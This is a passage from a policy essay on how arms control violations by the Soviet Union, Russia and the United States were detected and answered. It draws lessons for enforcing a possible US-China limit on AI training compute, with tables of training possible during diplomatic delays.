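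American officials suspected the military plant and argued with Moscow about it through the 1980s, but proof came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the tainted-meat explanation plausible, interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April 1979. The results, published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound to the southern edge of the city, and that livestock had died in villages further along the same line. Tainted meat would not have caused deaths in a line along the wind. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports the sequencing of the bacterium from the victims' preserved tissue and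 treats the accidental release as established.

For ten years after the outbreak, other governments strongly suspected a violation but had too little evidence to act on. Then, in late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. He described an enormous organisation that was engineering new pathogens, and the British passed his account to Washington.

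### Fifteen private complaints

Britain and the United States kept the matter quiet. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in early December 1989 and did not mention it. Internal Kremlin papers published in Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. (Leitenberg puts it in mid-March, but the Soviet papers support May.) The day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Gorbachev an account of the programme that left out a good deal.

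Two days later, US Secretary of State James Baker gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject while they were riding in a limousine. Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out." In late July, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer, which he delivered at the start of August: "We have no biological weapons."

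Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze, without success, to close the programme. He writes that the Politburo documents leave no doubt that Gorbachev knew of the programme while denying it to Bush, Baker and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The two governments obtained at most a set of visits in January 1991, which left their experts more suspicious than before.

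As Iklé had foreseen, the injured governments had other business with Moscow, which in 1990 included German reunification and Gorbachev's survival against hardliners at home. London and Washington were therefore willing to complain but not to punish the violation. In the deterrence condition, Pasechnik had raised the chance of detection (p) close to one, but the penalty (C) remained close to zero.

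A harsher response might also have failed, because it isn't clear that Soviet leaders fully controlled the programme. Military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, according to Leitenberg, and the approaches came in the weakest period of Gorbachev's rule. Events under Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, are better evidence for this explanation. Under American pressure in 1992, Yeltsin publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention. He issued a decree on 11 April to bring Russia into compliance, and promised to dismiss the officers responsible. The officers kept their posts, and the Defence Ministry kept its institutes running in secret.

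After further defections, the American and British governments concluded that the programme was still operating in September 1992, and that month they pushed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement. In the text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, Russia reported that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. It also agreed to let both governments visit its facilities. Alibek defected that autumn and told them much more about the programme.

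Western teams visited some civilian sites, but talks on access to the military ones ran from 1993 to 1996 and ended without agreement. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators and says Yeltsin lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton. American and European aid was more successful. By paying to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities, aid programmes gave outsiders access to them and assurance that the work there had become legitimate. The Defence Ministry's three main laboratories stayed closed. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and claimed that the Soviet programme had always been defensive.

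### What Washington alleges now

American accusations have continued. In 2022 the State Department found that Russia, China and North Korea had all failed to comply with the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The department's April 2025 compliance report said nobody had verified that China had dismantled the offensive programme it ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 report as "information noise", saying it lacked conclusive evidence, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

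The 2025 report also illustrates the usual response to such a finding. Under the Vienna Document, European and North American states exchange data on their armed forces every year. The State Department (2025) found that Russia had provided none since December 2021. The steps it listed in response were strong statements at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and a promise to keep pursuing the matter there, in other forums and with allies.

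In autumn 2026, the death of a worker at a Russian plague laboratory revived the old suspicions. She had pneumonia when she died, and the authorities monitored nearly 200 of her contacts but denied that plague had killed her (Young 2026, *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*). On 7 October the World Health Organization said that Moscow had given it too little information for a full risk assessment (ABC News 2026, *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died*). The State Department also asked Moscow for more information (Knox 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*). No public evidence points to weapons work, but Russia's anti-plague institutes once supported the Soviet programme, and the convention still gives nobody the right to inspect them.

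### Failure to detect or failure to respond

The Soviet Union was in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975, and no senior insider described the programme to the West until 1989. The main failure in those fourteen years was in detection, and the governments that wrote the treaty had made that failure likely by dropping inspections. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for starting it.

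After 1989, the main failure was in responding to the violation. By 1992, Britain and the United States had a senior witness, their own experts' observations and a public confession from Russia's president. Even then, they do not appear to have imposed any serious penalty. Better detection in the 1970s would probably have shortened the programme, because Soviet leaders cared a good deal about concealing it. But it would not have settled what to do if Moscow denied everything, as it did for two years after Pasechnik's defection.

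### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could help to guide interceptors for the nationwide missile defence that the treaty was meant to prevent. In the summer of 1983 American satellite photographs revealed a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report from the mid-1980s, put it more than 450 miles from the closest border and pointing north-east across Soviet territory. The complex was 479 feet long and 288 feet wide. By August 1983 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was already criticising the Reagan administration's silence, in *Soviet SALT Cheating*.

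The radar's location seems to have been a shortcut more than part of a plan to fight a nuclear war. In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the American arms control specialist Michael Krepon retold the decision from a book by two Soviet experts, Savel'yev and Detinov. A legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff preferred to save money by building further south. They also had a cover story with some truth to it, that the radar tracked objects in space.

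Soviet officials knew the accusation was correct. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, the Central Committee staff member Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The American evidence also convinced defenders of arms control. Krepon recalls that Paul Warnke, a former chief arms negotiator, testified to Congress that the radar was a violation, and that Robert McNamara and George Kennan were among those who rejected the Soviet explanation in print. The Yellow Rain allegations had never convinced sceptics in this way.

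Moscow first tried to trade the radar for American concessions. An internal Soviet paper in the National Security Archive suggested pausing construction if Washington did the same at its radars in Britain. As a last resort, it proposed dismantling the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, which would have restricted the missile defence that President Ronald Reagan wanted to build. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet diplomat, made much the same offer in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

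The Americans refused to make concessions. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the ABM Treaty review in Geneva that August records that the US negotiator told Karpov there would be no joint statement unless the two sides resolved the radar issue. On 31 August the US delegation said the radar made it "impossible to conclude any future arms agreements" on strategic weapons or space defences, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). Washington also considered declaring a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

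The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Shevardnadze next offered to turn the site into an international space centre and said it would be a pity to lose it. American officials considered ways for Moscow to save face. In the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, advisers to Secretary of State George Shultz thought the most likely solution was for the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar and reuse what it could, alongside a joint statement on the ABM Treaty.

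In September 1989 Gorbachev promised Bush in a letter to dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Dismantling began in May 1990.

### Did holding up new treaties work?

The usual American account, given in Asia Times, is that pressure worked. The United States made progress in nuclear arms talks conditional on the radar, the Bush administration kept Reagan's policy, and Moscow gave in. The order of events fits this account. Thirteen months after the Americans had ruled out new strategic agreements, the Soviet Union dropped its demand for something in return, and officials on both sides described the dismantling as meant to clear the way for a strategic arms treaty, according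 to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

The rival explanation is that Gorbachev was making concessions everywhere. By August 1988 American diplomats had been demanding the radar's removal for more than five years, and his predecessors had not agreed to it. While the radar still stood, Gorbachev agreed to abolish intermediate-range missiles in 1987, announced large cuts in Soviet forces in 1988 and had withdrawn from Afghanistan by early 1989. Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes how, in September 1987, the Soviet side also dropped its condition that progress on strategic cuts depend on an understanding about the ABM Treaty. Washington signed the 1987 missile treaty despite the radar, so it was not consistently refusing to deal.

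The United States had made the Krasnoyarsk radar an obstacle to a strategic arms treaty, but Bush signed that treaty in July 1991 with the Soviet biological programme still running. Gorbachev wanted good relations with the West in both cases, so that wish doesn't explain why the Soviet Union admitted one violation and hid the other. It also doesn't explain why Soviet officials who knew by 1986 that they were in the wrong about the radar spent most of the next three years asking for something in return. Shevardnadze told parliament in October 1989 that the main plank of Soviet foreign policy was "not to conceal, (but) to acknowledge and to correct mistakes." Nine months later he read Baker a prepared denial about biological weapons.

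This comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of American pressure. The radar was unfinished, visible from space and of modest military value, so Moscow lost little by giving it up. The biological weapons program had powerful backers, and admitting to it would have exposed nearly two decades of lying. American pressure probably settled the terms and the timing, but only because Gorbachev wanted the treaty. Threatening not to sign would not have moved a leader who did not care about it. Withholding the treaty also delayed cuts in Soviet missiles that Washington wanted.

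### Data centres, radars and fermenters

A large data centre, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, would be hard to hide from satellites. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling, so the site would need power lines and cooling equipment that are visible from above. But the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work, as Biopreparat's fermenters could, and a photograph that shows which way a radar faces cannot show what a chip is computing. A government that wanted to cheat might therefore use a known commercial data centre, and other states might learn of the violation only from inspectors or from an AI engineer who defected, as Pasechnik did.

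The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by regulating features that satellites could see. An early-warning radar and one that guides interceptors can be difficult to tell apart, so the treaty restricted where a radar could stand and which way it could face. Under the MIRI draft's comparable rule on clusters, a large data centre that refused inspectors would be in violation whatever it was computing.

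Time is the greater difficulty. The cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, and the table shows how much computation it would complete during the delays in the two Soviet cases.

| Delay | Length | Training possible meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik's defection to the first formal protest | About 200 days | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Pasechnik's defection to the first visits | About 440 days | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
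| American refusal of new treaties to Gorbachev's promise | About 390 days | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Discovery of the radar to the start of dismantling | Nearly 7 years | 9 × 10^27 FLOP |

The cluster would have passed the MIRI ceiling about 700 times over before the ambassadors delivered their first protest. Governments responded slowly to these violations, which did not seem urgent, and would presumably move faster if they feared a superintelligence. But they would have to move much faster, and the response that succeeded was the slowest.

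American diplomats could spend seven years on the Krasnoyarsk radar because it was of no use to the Soviet Union until it was finished. A data centre under construction likewise gives its owner no model, so slow pressure is most likely to work before the chips start running. After that, the violator can have a model to keep. Demolition removed the radar for good, but Zilinskas presumes that Russian military collections still hold the Soviet biological weapons programme's engineered strains, and that government archives still hold the recipes for making them. Model weights would be even easier to store, and a government that already had them could agree to close the data centre and lose very little.

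## Open breach and withdrawal: the INF Treaty and New START

The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban and the ABM Treaty while claiming to keep both. A government can also openly abandon a limit, and most arms control treaties allow withdrawal after a few months' notice. The United States left the ABM Treaty this way in 2002. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, after years of accusing Russia of a violation that Russia denied. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended it.

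### How NATO obtained the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometres. It could hit most of NATO's European members from Soviet soil but could not reach the United States, so some European leaders doubted that Washington would risk its own cities to answer an attack on theirs. In December 1979 NATO agreed to put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in five European countries from 1983, and to negotiate in the meantime. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived and returned in 1985. Two years later Gorbachev accepted a complete ban on these missiles, which Reagan had proposed in 1981.

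The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, prohibited all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors could visit listed bases and storage sites at short notice, and each side kept inspectors stationed outside one missile plant in the other's country. These inspection rights ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides finished destroying the missiles. After that, each government had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

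### Two lawful tests, one banned missile

Russia probably began secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence. The INF Treaty allowed either side to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

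American intelligence noticed the tests in 2008 but needed years to work out that the missile was ground-launched. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Obama administration briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and told NATO in January 2014. Some senators suspected the administration of keeping quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010, but the slow build-up of evidence explains the delay at least as well.

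A state could evade a compute limit by a similar method. It might train a model in several stages at different sites, keep each stage under the ceiling, and describe each as a separate project. Inspectors who judged the runs one at a time would find no violation.

### Protests, meetings and sanctions

In July 2014 the State Department publicly found Russia in violation of the INF Treaty, without naming the missile or giving its evidence. Russia said it had investigated and considered the case closed. It also accused the United States of three violations. Two of the charges were weak. They concerned target missiles for testing defences, which carried no warheads, and armed drones, which return to base as aircraft do. The third was harder to dismiss because the United States was installing Mk-41 launchers in Romania for missile defence interceptors, and American ships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles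 from Mk-41s. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and fire control equipment for Tomahawks, but the treaty gave Russia no way to check.

Exposure may have delayed Russia's deployment of the missile, but at best only that last step. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in December 2015 that Russia was not free to go ahead openly and had not begun to deploy the missile. Russia began deploying it a year later, after it had finished its flight tests.

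The United States next turned to the treaty's Special Verification Commission, which either party could summon. It met in November 2016, for the first time in 16 years, and again in December 2017. The commission had no power to decide who was right, so Russia lost nothing by attending, and each side repeated its charges. By the second meeting the United States had named the 9M729, so Russia admitted that the missile existed and said instead that it had never flown more than 480 kilometres.

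The Trump administration added economic pressure on 20 December 2017, when the Commerce Department put two of the missile's makers, Novator and Titan-Barrikady, on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American goods and technology to listed companies. The measures were "intended to induce the Russian Federation to return to compliance", according to the strategy quoted in CM Trade Law's *Russian Companies Supporting New Cruise Missile Added to BIS Entity List* (2018). But both firms were already on the U.S. Department of State's *CAATSA Section 231(d) Defense and Intelligence Sectors* (2017), drawn up two months earlier under a law that threatens sanctions against anyone doing major business with them. A Russian missile designer probably bought little from the United States in any case. The added restrictions could not outweigh the value of a weapon the Russian military had wanted for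 a decade.

### Why Washington could not repeat 1983

NATO's 1983 missile deployment was the strongest precedent for making Moscow give up missiles. The Pershing II could have struck Soviet command centres within minutes, and only a ban would remove it. From 2014, some American analysts and members of Congress wanted to recreate that pressure by developing a new ground-launched missile.

The threat was much weaker the second time. The United States could research the banned missiles without breaking the treaty, but could not test or deploy them, and Congress authorised only $58 million for military responses in its 2018 defence bill. Few European governments wanted such missiles on their soil after the mass protests of the 1980s. In June 2019, weeks before the treaty ended, NATO's defence ministers confirmed that the alliance did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

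Washington also muddled what Russia would gain by complying. In December 2015 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, described military investments the United States would make "irrespective of Russia's decisions to return to compliance". As Schelling argued about compellence, an opponent has little reason to give way if the pressure will continue anyway. The Trump administration corrected this in 2017 by promising to drop its research and sanctions if Russia complied, but by then Russia had deployed the missile.

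The violation didn't seem urgent enough to justify a stronger response. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, thought it gave Russia no "significant military advantage", because Russian aircraft, ships and longer-range missiles could already reach the same targets. Russia therefore had less to gain from the violation, but the United States was also less willing to act to stop it.

### The sixty-day ultimatum

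On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach", a legal term for a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty, and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. The ultimatum had a deadline and a clear demand, as Schelling recommended, but Trump had already announced the withdrawal, so Russian leaders could reasonably doubt that destroying the missile would save the treaty.

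It worked better on the allies. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". On the day of the ultimatum, all the foreign ministers endorsed the American finding. The alliance had taken more than four years from the public accusation to agree that a violation had occurred.

When American and Russian diplomats met in Geneva on 15 January 2019, the Russians offered to show the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range if the Americans would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, saying that an inspection could not establish how far the missile could fly, and insisted that Russia destroy it. The objection was sound, because a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel and flight path. But the refusal left Russia to choose between publicly admitting guilt and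 letting a treaty it disliked end. Both governments suspended their obligations on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### Did Washington want to leave anyway?

Trump cited both Russia's violation and China as reasons for withdrawing from the INF Treaty. China had never joined the treaty and had built up a large force of the missiles it banned, while the United States had none on land. John Bolton, the national security adviser who carried the decision to Moscow, had argued before joining the administration that Washington should treat the breach "as an opportunity to withdraw". People who held this view were not seeking Russian compliance, which would have made withdrawal harder to justify.

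But the violation was not a pretext. Obama's officials had spent years trying to save the treaty, Trump's officials called it a pillar of international stability in December 2017, and Germany, which badly wanted to keep it, agreed that the Russian missile violated it. Most likely, the violation weakened the treaty's defenders in Washington until people who wanted to leave because of China prevailed.

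Moscow had the same complaint about third countries. In 2007 Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to withdraw so it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments supported a Russian proposal at the UN to open the treaty to all countries, but no other country took it up. By 2018 neither party valued the treaty enough to give up much to keep it, and enforcement depends on the punishing country wanting the agreement restored. A compute limit between the United States and China would at least bind the rival each worries about most, but it would face the same problem if a company elsewhere came close to catching up.

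### Whether leaving punished Russia

Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, had warned Congress before the withdrawal that Moscow might see it "as a reward rather than as a punishment". He wanted Russia, not the United States, to bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. Russia could have given notice at any time, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that it stayed in to delay an American response while it finished the missile. Russia evidently thought that leaving openly would have worse consequences than cheating, and the American withdrawal spared it those consequences.

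Russia also had a head start. When the treaty ended, Russia already had several battalions of the 9M729 in the field, while the U.S. Department of Defense said American programmes were "in the early stages" because the United States had "scrupulously complied". This is very close to the outcome Iklé predicted in 1961, in which a violator that is caught ends up no worse off than if nobody had signed.

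Putin then offered a moratorium in 2019, promising not to deploy the once-banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because the 9M729 was already deployed. The United States did go on to deploy weapons the treaty had banned, mostly in Asia. The US Army took its new Typhon launcher to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. The Typhon fires Tomahawks and uses a variant of the Mk-41, according to Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. This makes Russia's complaint about the Romanian site look less frivolous, though it doesn't prove that the site broke the treaty.

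On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said it no longer felt bound by the moratorium, citing the Typhon exercises. Three days earlier Putin had said Russia had begun serial production of the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile first fired at Ukraine in November 2024. Russia planned to station the missile in Belarus. Russia's 9M729 force had grown more slowly, from four battalions in 2019 to perhaps five.

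The withdrawal hurt Russia somewhat. American missiles near its Pacific coast or in Germany, where Washington had agreed in 2024 to station Typhons, would threaten targets that the treaty had protected. In July 2025, however, the Pentagon was still reviewing the German plan. On balance, the withdrawal freed Russia more than it punished it, at least in Europe, where the violation had taken place. The United States gained most against China, which had not violated the treaty.

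### New START after the suspension

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both sides met the limits by 2018, with on-site inspections and regular data exchanges. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed.

Russia blocked New START inspections in August 2022. In February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would still respect the numerical limits. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid. In March, a senior Russian diplomat said Russia had also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests, according to *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens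 drills* (Isachenkov, 2023).

The United States responded in kind. It withheld its own data in March, then in June stopped most notifications and revoked visas for Russian inspectors. It stayed within the treaty's limits and offered unconditional talks on a future framework, according to Madhani (2023), in *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*. The countermeasures deprived Russia only of information it had already decided to do without, and they did not restore inspections.

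The United States could have responded more harshly by loading spare warheads from storage onto its missiles. But Russia could have done the same, perhaps faster. Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, told senators in February 2026 that Russia could pull ahead quickly if the United States began expanding its deployed force. A country that might lose an arms race has good reason to choose a milder response. The restraint probably helped, since both sides seem to have stayed at or near the limits until the treaty ended.

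In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits informally for another year if the United States did too. Trump first called this a good idea, then told The New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires." When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", and asked for a new and better one (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). American opponents of the treaty said it had kept the country from deploying enough weapons to deter both Russia and China (Cyprus Mail, *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits*, 2026). China, which was not a party to either treaty, had become a reason to let New START go, as it had with the INF Treaty.

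No binding agreement has replaced New START. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

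On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and no steps towards limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out.

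### Supreme interests and the exit from the ABM Treaty

Russia's conduct in both cases was open to legal challenge, but the American exit from the ABM Treaty was not. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice, arguing that the United States needed defences against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

Bush used a type of withdrawal clause common in arms control since the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give notice and say what the events are. No court or council reviews the party's decision, so the only limit is what the government is willing to claim in public. The INF Treaty had an almost identical clause, and New START had a similar one with three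 months' notice.

States insist on withdrawal clauses because few would give up a major weapon forever based on a guess about the future. The clauses also have some benefit for the other side, because a government that can leave lawfully has less reason to cheat, and its rival gets a warning before it leaves.

Putin called the American decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. On 14 June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads and had never come into force. Otherwise relations went on much as before. Bush and Putin had signed a new treaty reducing deployed warheads three weeks earlier. By using the withdrawal clause, Washington got its missile defence and avoided most of the hostility that Chayes and Chayes had expected a violation to bring.

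The damage came later and was hard to trace to one decision. No longer bound by the ABM Treaty, the United States planned missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, and in 2007 Putin threatened to leave the INF Treaty in response. The Romanian site that Russia complained about for years came from a later version of the same project. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and called them a response to the American withdrawal. It is impossible to know how many of these weapons Russia would have built anyway.

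### A compute limit that either side can leave

A compute limit between the United States and China would almost certainly have a withdrawal clause. If either country used it, that would not be a violation, so the responses written for cheating would not apply unless the drafters had extended them to withdrawal. Some proposals for agreed penalties are meant to do this.

Notice of withdrawal would give the other side time to respond. The table shows how long after announcing its exit a state would complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP if it waited out the notice period and then used a cluster it already had.

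| Notice observed | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 290 days | About 29 days |
| Three months, as in New START | About 380 days | About 120 days |
| Six months, as in the ABM and INF treaties | About 470 days | About 210 days |

The first row may be the most realistic. In 2019 the United States suspended its INF obligations the day it gave notice of withdrawal, saying Russia was in material breach, but it did not test a banned missile until the treaty had ended. Russia suspended New START without notice. A government could accuse its rival of a breach, suspend the compute limit and start training the same day. Even a government that observed the notice period could use it to buy chips and connect data centres, unless the agreement forbade that.

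If a country left a compute limit, the others could restore the balance much faster than they could with missiles. The United States had no INF-range missile ready in 2019, but a country that had kept to a compute limit would still have large data centres running existing models, and could switch them to training within days or weeks. A state that left openly would therefore gain only a small head start. Its main penalty would be a resumed race, which would do little to deter a government that expected to win. When the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001, it knew that Russia could not afford to match an American missile defence. A country is likewise more likely to leave a compute limit if it believes it has the advantage, and for now that country is the United States, which has better access to chips.

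Disputes that have nothing to do with AI could also end a compute limit. Putin suspended New START over Ukraine. China and the United States held talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In the next Taiwan crisis, either government could easily cite "supreme interests" as grounds for withdrawing from a compute limit.

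## Economic sanctions against a great power

If a government responds to a violation only by resuming its own training runs, the violator is little worse off. Economic sanctions could add a penalty. American sanctions on the makers of Russia's 9M729 missile barely tested this, because the two weapons firms lost access to goods they probably didn't need. Sanctions on a whole economy can cost a country far more, and researchers have disagreed for forty years about how often they work.

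Sanctions restrict trade or finance to make a government change its behaviour. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) describes two ways this could happen. Leaders may decide that the disputed policy isn't worth the lost income, or the public may turn on them until they concede or lose power. Pape distinguishes sanctions from trade wars, in which a state wants only better terms of trade, and from economic warfare, in which it tries to shrink an opponent's military capacity whether or not the opponent changes its mind. Other states could likewise respond to a compute violation by trying to persuade the violator to stop or by taking away its means of continuing.

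### Counting successes

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), from the Peterson Institute for International Economics. It covers 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000, split into 204 observations because some episodes had several targets or goals. The researchers scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 70 observations, or 34 per cent. The threshold is low, since a score of 9 means only that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the government partly achieved.

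Pape had rechecked the 1990 edition of the same study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the other side's demands, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and nothing else explained the concession better. Only five of the 40 met these criteria. Force had settled 18 of the others, including India's 1948 dispute with the princely state of Hyderabad, which ended when the Indian army conquered it in four days. In eight more cases the target never made the concession, six were ordinary trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and three were unclear.

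Hufbauer and colleagues disagree with Pape mostly about cases that combined sanctions with force. They ask whether sanctions helped, while he asks whether sanctions would have been enough alone. Governments usually combine their tools, so the looser question of whether sanctions helped is often more practical. But an army can't complete the coercion that sanctions began against a nuclear-armed state, so Pape's question is closer to the one a compute limit raises.

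Pape's answers are not always convincing. Hufbauer and colleagues, like Biddle, credited American economic pressure with ending the British and French attack on Suez in 1956. Pape credits the Soviet Union's threat of nuclear attack, citing evidence that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared a general nuclear war. Most accounts of the crisis give more weight to the run on the pound. If Pape is right, however, Suez can no longer serve as the best example of a major power yielding to economic pressure.

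Both studies may also miss the easiest successes. A government that expects sanctions to hurt can give way as soon as a rival threatens them, so the episode never appears on a list of imposed sanctions. The political scientist Daniel Drezner was among those who argued in the early 2000s that threats might therefore work better than the sanctions themselves. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset built to test this idea. In 567 of its 1,412 cases, or 40 per cent, the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. Later tests have supported many of the theory's predictions. The record of imposed sanctions probably understates what economic pressure can achieve, though nearly half of the dataset consists of trade disputes, in which the demands are usually smaller than giving up a strategic technology.

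Selection also distorts the record in the opposite direction, because governments mostly choose to sanction weak countries. In the typical case that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. They found that this ratio had little effect on success, but they had too few targets near the sender's size to tell much about how sanctions between equals would go. The other features they examined suggest that a compute violator would be a difficult target.

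| Episodes | At least partly successful |
|---|---|
| All | 34% |
| Modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% |
| Other major policy changes | 30% |
| Other major policy changes, democratic target | 29% |
| Other major policy changes, autocratic target | 9% |
| Other major policy changes, hostile relations beforehand | 0% |

Hufbauer and colleagues classed demands such as surrendering territory as "other major policy changes." An American demand that China abandon a large training run would probably belong in the last two rows, and a Chinese demand on the United States in the last row. The whole category has only 33 observations, so the zero may be partly due to chance. Their statistical models also did not confirm several of the patterns in their simple tables. But the direction makes sense, because a rival has less trade and goodwill to lose than a friend, and more reason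 to fear that one concession will lead to another.

### When the target was a great power

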